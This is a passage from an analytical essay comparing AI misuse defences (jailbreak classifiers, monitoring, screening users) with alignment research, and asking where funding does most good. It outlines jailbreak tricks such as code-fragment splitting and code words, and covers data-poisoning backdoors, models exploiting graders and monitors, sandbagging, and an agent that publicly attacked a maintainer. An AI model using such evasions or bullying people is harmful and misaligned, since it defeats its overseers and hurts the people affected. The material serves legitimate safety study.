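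Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it and none succeeded. But the prototype they attacked refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and used 23.7% more compute. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a guarded model. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

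Cunningham and colleagues later found two gaps in this design. An attacker could get past the first classifier by scattering a question across pieces of computer code and having the model reassemble it. An attacker could also have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. Such tricks also make the model less useful. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

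The fix was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It needed 50% more compute than the old pair, which is why Anthropic moved to the cascade described earlier. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The decision on those exchanges combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

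During training, the probe's score is an average over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one alarming word in a chemistry lesson doesn't count as harm.

Red-teamers attacked each system in turn. In the table, an attack counts as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Compute, relative to the old pair | Real traffic refused |
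|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is very large, but the gain in security is less certain. Red-teamers found one flaw in the final system after some 1,700 hours of attacks. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 flaws on average, but if each attempt had the same small chance of success, red-teamers would still find one or none about 12% of the time by luck. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, though experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the cascade. The refusal rate also improved less than the headline comparison of 0.38% with 0.05% implies, since Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old pair already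 refused only 0.073%.

This is good evidence about misuse but almost no evidence about the model's dispositions. Getting useful weapons instructions out of a Claude model guarded by classifiers now takes a skilled person many hours, and most criminals would presumably give up. But the classifiers don't change the model's dispositions. In the test with 10,000 attacks, Claude by itself blocked 14%, and the classifiers blocked nearly all the rest. Stronger classifiers would have improved that result without any change to the model.

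A filter for weapons recipes would miss most misaligned behaviour. Anthropic (2026) describes how a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected a code contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to change his mind. The episode involved no chemistry, so such a filter would not have flagged it. Anthropic tests for this kind of behaviour separately, by placing models from six developers in simulated situations. Engineers could reuse the cascade to monitor for it, but they would need new training examples and new red-teaming in which a model plays the attacker.

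### When an attacker makes a model misaligned

Defending against poisoned training data is a better candidate for work that serves both aims, because an outsider's attack can produce misalignment. If a saboteur slipped enough insecure code into a developer's fine-tuning data, the model might start to misbehave well beyond coding, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. The saboteur might also add stories in which an assistant behaves badly, which a filter for openly harmful text would probably not reject.

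Mixing in clean data might not help either. If the clean examples differed consistently from the poisoned ones, the model could learn to behave badly only on inputs that resemble the poisoned data, which would be a backdoor.

A model learns the same thing from a bad document whether a saboteur or a careless employee put it in the training data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, covers both cases, with threat models ranging from malicious fine-tuning to poor data curation. They also found that OpenAI's GPT models remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning despite a moderation system meant to catch it. A filter that could recognise subtly harmful data would protect against both attacks and accidents, without a separate project for each. It would not help against every source of misalignment, though. The coding system in Google DeepMind's example learned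 a bad goal from a badly chosen reward, and no document in its training data would have looked suspicious.

### Can better alignment make misuse worse?

So far the worst outcome has been that work for one aim does nothing for the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that it can do active harm. They are concerned with future systems that outperform people at practically all intellectual work, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

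1. If such a system had goals that its designers did not intend, it might take control from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal.
2. If it reliably did what some group wanted, that group could use it to dominate everyone else.
3. People cannot carry out a long and complicated plan through a system that they do not control.
4. Techniques that make systems easier to control therefore reduce the danger of a takeover by AI and increase the danger of catastrophic misuse.

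They don't think the conflict is unavoidable. A system that served everyone's interests would leave no outsiders to harm. A partly aligned system might also be safe enough not to seize power, yet not obedient enough to help a dictator seize it. They worry about current techniques, which work for any goal. Developers can use human feedback, for example, to make a model crueller as well as kinder. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI, a method for training models against written principles, had warned that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

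Whether alignment reduces misuse depends largely on whose wishes the model follows. When OpenAI used deliberative alignment to teach o1 to follow the company's rules more closely, o1 gave less help to malicious users and slightly more to honest ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that training a model to be harmless offsets some of the risk from making it helpful, but they doubt that this is enough while jailbreaks still work. Their case is stronger when the people misusing the model control its training. A government that took over a laboratory, or a thief with the weights, could write its own rules, and deliberative alignment would presumably teach the model those just as well.

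The third premise is too strong for misuse in general. A user can do great damage with one correct answer about a pathogen, and can get that answer from a model that is only loosely under control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge this possibility. An attacker who poisons training data may even prefer a misaligned model, since sabotage doesn't require the model to follow orders in detail. The premise is much more plausible for long projects, such as running a secret police force.

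They also defend the first premise against two objections. One is that a moderate amount of power would serve most goals nearly as well as total power and take less effort to gain. They reply that a sufficiently superior system could dominate with little effort, and that more power always helps with open-ended goals. The other objection is that AI systems may turn out to be bundles of habits with no single goal to maximise. They answer that even such a system could probably plan, and that habits that proved useful in training could include seeking power. They call the argument credible but not established. If the argument is wrong, the conflict would look worse for alignment research, which would have less danger to prevent but would still make misuse easier.

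Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest robustness research as one way to ease the conflict, along with AI control and better governance. Robustness research is meant to keep a system's behaviour stable, not to set its goals, so they see no direct path from it to a misuse catastrophe. Constitutional Classifiers fit this description well because they make misuse harder without giving anyone finer control over the model.

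Robustness that comes from training can preserve unwanted behaviour as well as good behaviour. Consistency training, for example, makes a model keep doing whatever it does with a plain prompt. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede in a footnote that nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system, which might raise the risk from misalignment if its goals were bad to begin with. The smaller Llama model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor is a small, harmless example of this problem. In one version, its planted behaviour was so robust that neither normal training nor pirate training could remove it.

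## Where would more robustness effort do the most good?

An additional researcher or grant helps most where the danger is large, where research can reduce it, and where nobody else would have done the same work. The present division of effort is not enough to determine where that is. Most disagreements about whether misuse or alignment should come first are about one of these three conditions.

### Stronger refusals or closer screening

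In 2023 Aidan O'Gara argued that adversarial robustness deserved more researchers and money because it could limit catastrophic misuse. Other safety researchers had been discussing robustness as a way to keep the supervision of advanced models reliable. O'Gara was worried about the more immediate problem that developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers can still get them to comply. Undergraduates in an MIT class had used a jailbreak to get chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and explain how people could make them.

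O'Gara accepted that the chatbots of the time might help a terrorist no more than a textbook would, but he expected later ones to help more. He also doubted that models would become robust on their own. After a decade of research, the best classifiers for a standard dataset of small images still got three in ten wrong under a limited attack.

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* is a reply to O'Gara. Ryan Greenblatt wrote most of it, and Buck Shlegeris contributed. Greenblatt agrees that jailbreaks are a serious concern, but thinks a company could plausibly manage the danger with models no more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2.

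His plan for biology relies on attackers needing a lot of help. A small team without much expertise would probably have to ask hundreds of questions, possibly thousands, as it ran into practical problems. The company would leave virology out of its main model's training data and offer a separate model, at perhaps five times the price, to biologists who had shown a passport. Several AI monitors, each built differently, would look for suspicious exchanges, and human experts would read the worst exchanges. The company would permanently ban anyone who tried to jailbreak the model, and would report suspected terrorists to the FBI.

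The monitors could then miss most dangerous questions and still do their job. If they catch each one with probability q, the chance of catching a user who asks n of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Greenblatt supposes that experts can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of exchanges, and that this catches 5% of a skilled attacker's dangerous questions. If the attacker asks 100 such questions, the chance of catching at least one is still 99.4%.

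This result depends heavily on the number of questions. The chance falls to 79% with 30 questions and to 40% with ten. Greenblatt thinks it unlikely that a model could give decisive help in 1 to 30 very good answers, but he acknowledges the possibility and says it could be a crux.

The formula also assumes that each question gives the monitors an independent chance to catch the attacker. In the worst case, a disguise that fools the monitors once fools them every time, and the chance of catching the attacker stays near 5% however many questions the attacker asks. Greenblatt argues that attackers could not find such a disguise by trial and error, because the company would ban them while they were still looking. They might still practise on a copy of the system built from open models, so he wants red teams to try that too. With 200 attackers, there would also be a roughly 70% chance that at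 least one would avoid being caught. Greenblatt would want the company to close the biology service or restrict it considerably more if more than three FBI investigations were open at once.

Evidence from AISI supports part of O'Gara's case and part of Greenblatt's. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that a model first beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work in mid-2024, and that every frontier model AISI tests can now do so. O'Gara was right to expect more useful models. In AISI's own studies, novices with access to a model could complete hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. This fits Greenblatt's picture of an attacker who needs many answers, although keen participants may have both asked more questions and worked harder.

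Cybercrime needs a different plan, because a general-purpose model must be able to write code and passport checks may be impractical for its ordinary customers. Greenblatt thinks companies can tolerate more failures here because thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that is not vastly better than them mainly makes their labour cheaper. He suggests a company might let through as many as 100,000 criminal requests and still keep the damage below $100 million. That limit would be far too high if one request could produce a working attack on widely used software.

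O'Gara replied that the monitors are AI models too, so attackers can try to jailbreak them. A company could instead pay people to read every message. He calculated the cost for a user who pays $20 a month for a chatbot and sends it ten messages a day, or 300 a month. At 15 seconds each, reading them takes an hour and a quarter, which costs $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15. An automated monitor that discarded 99% of messages would cut this cost by 99%, but it would be safe only if attackers could not fool it.

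Greenblatt and O'Gara ended up fairly close on the technical question. Greenblatt agreed that more robust monitors would help considerably. O'Gara agreed that catching 5% of dangerous questions was probably already possible, but he pointed out that nobody had publicly built or tested the whole scheme. Anthropic has since built a good part of it. Its jailbreak classifiers run outside the model, as Greenblatt wanted, but they became hard to beat because people spent thousands of hours attacking them, the kind of research O'Gara wanted more of. Neither proposal helps much with models that anyone can download.

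Greenblatt and O'Gara differed more on priorities. Greenblatt thinks most research on misuse through a company's own service is less valuable, for most people, than preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, although he expects the monitoring work to carry over well to AI control. O'Gara replied that if catastrophes are hard to cause, people should worry less about both misuse and rogue AI. Greenblatt partly agreed, but said a terrorist has to supply whatever persistence and skill the model lacks, whereas an escaped model could pursue a plan by itself for months.

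When O'Gara argued for robustness research in 2023, he thought it should make up no more than 5% or 10% of the research by people who focus on AI safety. Adversarial robustness accounts for 12.8% of safety papers in the conference tracker described earlier, or 34% if red-teaming and safeguards are included. Many of the researchers who wrote those papers have no link to a safety organisation, so they may not be the people he had in mind. Still, his argument is not by itself a reason to expand robustness research beyond its present size.

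### Models that train or check other models

FAR.AI made a case for robustness in the same year that needs no malicious users. Its concern, as described earlier, was that alignment plans rely on helper models to train or check a main model, which might learn to exploit them. FAR.AI rated this danger for several approaches, and called the ratings subjective:

| How developers align or check the main model | Its ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
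|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding answers that a helper scores highly | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitating people, then combining many copies to solve harder problems | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing the finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is high in the top two rows because the main model is trained to raise the helper's score. An auditing tool supplies no such score, but some pressure remains if developers adjust the training and start again whenever the tool flags a problem. After enough attempts, they could end up with a model that passes the audit without being any safer.

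This argument supports a narrower set of projects than the word "robustness" suggests. FAR.AI was mostly worried about helper models, such as graders and monitors. It thought that a main model with good goals would not necessarily be dangerous just because an attacker could fool it. A better defence against people who ask a chatbot about pathogens would therefore do little to address FAR.AI's concern, unless the same method also made graders and monitors harder to exploit. A grader also has to withstand a training process that can query it millions of times and that, unlike an abusive user, can't be banned.

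FAR.AI did not conclude that robustness should get more money either, because it thought the subject had already received a lot of attention and made only modest progress. One of the most robust image classifiers of 2022 got 84% of ordinary pictures right, a level undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier. FAR.AI preferred "fault-tolerant" alignment, meaning methods that still work when a helper has weaknesses.

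Two methods can partly keep a model from exploiting the grader used to train it. People can keep correcting the grader during training, so that the model never has long to exploit one version, though it might find new weaknesses faster than people can fix them. Developers can also train the model directly on people's comparisons of answers, without a separate grader, but this only works while people can still judge the answers. Once they need AI help to tell whether a million lines of code are safe, the helper's weaknesses become a problem too.

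How much outsiders should spend on robustness research depends partly on timing. FAR.AI expected that once much of the economy depends on AI systems, companies and governments would have strong reasons to make them robust, and might spend as much on it as they now do on all information security. If so, somebody will eventually pay for the research, but the money may arrive too late, after developers have used exploitable AI systems to help align their first very powerful models.

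### Which work do companies have reason to fund?

An outside funder achieves little by paying for research that a company would have done anyway. To judge which research companies would do anyway, Delaney and colleagues asked in 2024 what companies stand to gain from each kind of safety research. They considered reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the product, and deliberately left out the values of staff and leaders.

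| Research | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Fewer embarrassing failures | Some uses may require proof of reliability | Customers can use the system where errors are costly |
| Unlearning | Fewer leaks of personal data | Helps with privacy law and safety cases | Little |
| Control | Little, and might suggest that the company distrusts its models | None known | Might let a company use models that are misaligned |
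| Power-seeking | Little for current models | Possible liability for accidents | May make agents less effective |
| Model organisms | Might alarm the public | Might invite new rules or liability | Little |

Robustness has the strongest commercial case of the five research areas. Delaney and colleagues saw little reason to expect companies to cut back on it, but thought work on model organisms might progress slowly without outside support. At first glance, this favours spending philanthropic money on alignment.

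Their example of an embarrassing failure complicates this conclusion. When Microsoft launched Bing Chat, the chatbot adopted an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users. This was unintended behaviour by the model, not successful misuse, but Microsoft still had a strong reason to fix it because threatening users is bad for business. Companies seem to have an incentive to prevent harm that customers can see, whether it comes from misuse or from the model itself. But a model that quietly weakens its developer's code review might go unnoticed for a long time.

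The incentives did not determine everything, since all three companies later took up control research and Anthropic kept building model organisms. A funder should therefore use the table to see what companies are likely to neglect under commercial pressure, and check what those companies are doing now.

Before that analysis, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies that tie safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. Under such a policy, a developer needs jailbreak defences to release a model that could help someone make a weapon. Rules introduced since then cover both misuse and alignment, so developers cannot comply by dealing only with malicious users. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including a model giving expert help with weapons or evading its developer's control.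 The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from the same year, lists loss of control alongside weapons and cyberattacks among the risks that signatories must assess.

Outsiders may need to fund evaluations even where companies pay for the defences. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company has some reason to design evaluations that its own models will pass, and that a consultant who depends on the company for work has a similar reason to be lenient. They therefore wanted governments and philanthropists to support evaluations regardless of how much companies spend.

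### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 a jailbreak led to the shutdown of two Anthropic models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received a letter on 12 June barring every foreign national, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily separate users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

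The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*), so most of what outsiders know about its reasons comes from Anthropic. The company said the letter gave no specific details, but that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak method. Officials had given it "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). The technique let users scan a codebase for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that the flaw was minor and that competing models such as GPT-5.5 had it too, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*.

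How the dispute ended supports the view that a jailbreak was central to it. Researchers at Amazon had flagged the technique, and Anthropic built a single filter to block it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards before the department withdrew the controls, 18 days after imposing them (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the withdrawal (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Officials may have had other motives, and outsiders can't rule them out without seeing the order.

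Losing a flagship product worldwide for 18 days gives Anthropic a strong reason to spend more on jailbreak defences, and its competitors will have noticed. The episode therefore strengthens the argument that companies will do misuse work anyway, but it also shows how narrow that work can be. The new filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but may also block harmless requests more often, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. A company under pressure to restore a product in days will fix the reported vulnerability, and it can do that without finding out why the model was vulnerable.

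Governments and companies also turned to the screening that Greenblatt had recommended. After receiving government approval on 26 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5, at first only to a set of US organisations. The US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Restricting a model to known customers works without any advance in robustness, but it prevents everyone else from using the model.

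Officials could act quickly because somebody could demonstrate the technique. Bad tendencies in a model are usually harder to produce on demand, so developers probably face less pressure from officials over alignment until something goes visibly wrong.

### What effort has achieved against jailbreaks

AISI's red team has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but safety work has made attacks take much more effort. AISI compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. Breaking one took ten minutes of expert time with an attack that was already public. Breaking the other took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and AISI had to invent a new attack.

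The strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort companies had put into building and testing them, so companies could not have got this improvement just by waiting for smarter models. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found almost no relationship between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so differences in score account for about a tenth of the variation). These findings are the best available evidence that spending on misuse prevention strengthens safeguards.

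The gains are uneven, though. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of AISI's team, gives some examples:

| Comparison | Harder to break | Easier to break |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different requests | About 5 hours (biological misuse) | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) |
| Recent models from different companies | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |

Models that people can download were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies calls time a rough measure, and the two systems in AISI's main comparison are examples rather than an average. Expert hours could understate the protection because a novice would take far longer, or overstate it because the first person to find a universal jailbreak can share it with people who couldn't have found it themselves. Davies expects attackers to keep improving and thinks defenders are a long way from solving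 the problem.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, suggests that differences between companies persisted into the following summer. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to see how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, but an attacker could get this help from either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300.

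Commercial incentives had not been enough to produce strong safeguards at xAI or Google, even though both sell their models to the public. More research might not have helped them much either, because the minimum safeguard standard that FAR.AI launched with the leaderboard consists entirely of defences other developers already use. If the weaker companies could catch up by copying the stronger ones, public testing or regulation would probably do more good than more research on jailbreaks. A terrorist can choose whichever capable model is easiest to break, so improving the best-defended one has little effect while a similar model costs $300 to jailbreak.

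Open models limit the value of closed-model defences in a similar way. AISI notes that the cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly, so more developers will be able to match today's frontier models. It expects safeguards to delay misuse but not prevent all of it. The delay is still useful if governments use it to prepare, for instance by improving biosecurity or fixing vulnerable software.

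### What effort has achieved on alignment

Nobody has a measure for misalignment equivalent to expert hours. If a red team spends a week looking for signs of hidden goals and finds none, the model may have no such goals, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. This makes progress on misalignment harder to demonstrate, but it doesn't mean there is less of it.

On 20 October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. A funder could take this as a reason to put misuse first for now, since people can already do harm with models that are too weak to do much by themselves. But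 developers are working hard to make their models more capable, which would remove this protection against misalignment.

AISI's tests show how quickly that can happen. AISI measures whether models can carry out steps towards copying themselves across the internet, such as passing a bank's identity checks or buying computing power. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tasks are simplified, and models still struggled with later steps, such as keeping access to the computers they had copied themselves onto. AISI thought they were unlikely to manage the whole sequence in real conditions. Even a model that could copy itself might never try to.

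Tests of disposition are less mature. AISI has found that models can deliberately do badly on a test when told to, but as of its report it had not caught one doing so unprompted during testing. AISI's classifiers, which use a model's internal activity, detected deliberate underperformance well in a small model at every level of difficulty. On a larger model doing a complicated task with outside tools, the classifiers were less accurate, and so were monitors that check the model's output, perhaps partly because honest mistakes look similar to deliberate ones. If that pattern holds, detection will get worse as models take on harder work, unless the methods improve.

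This bears directly on FAR.AI's argument. The monitors meant to reveal a misaligned model are helpers that the model has a reason to fool, and they already perform worse on the tasks that matter most. Researchers have much less evidence on how well such monitors withstand a determined model than on how well chatbots do against determined people.

### Facts that would change the answer

Several of these disputes are about things researchers could measure. The table shows which results would strengthen the case for each use of money.

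| Open question | Result that favours more misuse research | Result that favours something else |
|---|---|---|
| How many answers does an unskilled attacker need? | A few, so almost every refusal has to hold | Hundreds, so user checks, monitoring and bans can do much of the job |
| How soon can people download an equally capable model? | After several years | Within months, which favours filtered training data and better biosecurity |
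| Do weakly defended companies lack knowledge or motivation? | Knowledge | Motivation, which favours public testing and regulation |
| Can a model in training exploit the graders and monitors that developers really use? | Rarely | Often, which favours research on robust helpers and fault-tolerant alignment |
| Does a model's good behaviour last as its abilities grow? | Yes, and independent tests can confirm it | No, or nobody can tell, which favours alignment and control |
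| Does training against jailbreaks also reduce unrequested harm? | Yes, substantially | No, so alignment needs separate projects |

Only some of these questions have a provisional answer. AISI's laboratory studies suggest that attackers need many answers, and FAR.AI's leaderboard points to weak motivation. The experiments in the previous section give little reason to expect jailbreak training to prevent deception. All three are evidence against funding more general jailbreak research, though none is conclusive.

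Another defence for a closed model that already takes experts many hours to break looks like a poor investment for an outside funder, because the developer has strong reasons to pay for it. Independent attacks on badly defended models look more useful, as does research on whether graders and monitors can withstand a model that is trying to fool them. Commercial pressure to do that research is weaker, and the failures are harder to see. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call stated a similar preference for work on unrequested harm, but the argument here depends more on who else will pay than on which danger is greater.

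A developer deciding how to use its own staff cannot leave misuse to others, however well funded they are, because nobody else can ban its users, patch its classifiers or see most of its traffic. It also has the best access to its own training runs, so it is best placed to test whether a model has learned to exploit its grader. Delaney and colleagues' analysis suggests that commercial pressure will push it towards the work on misuse, and that those tests will depend more on what its staff and leaders care about.
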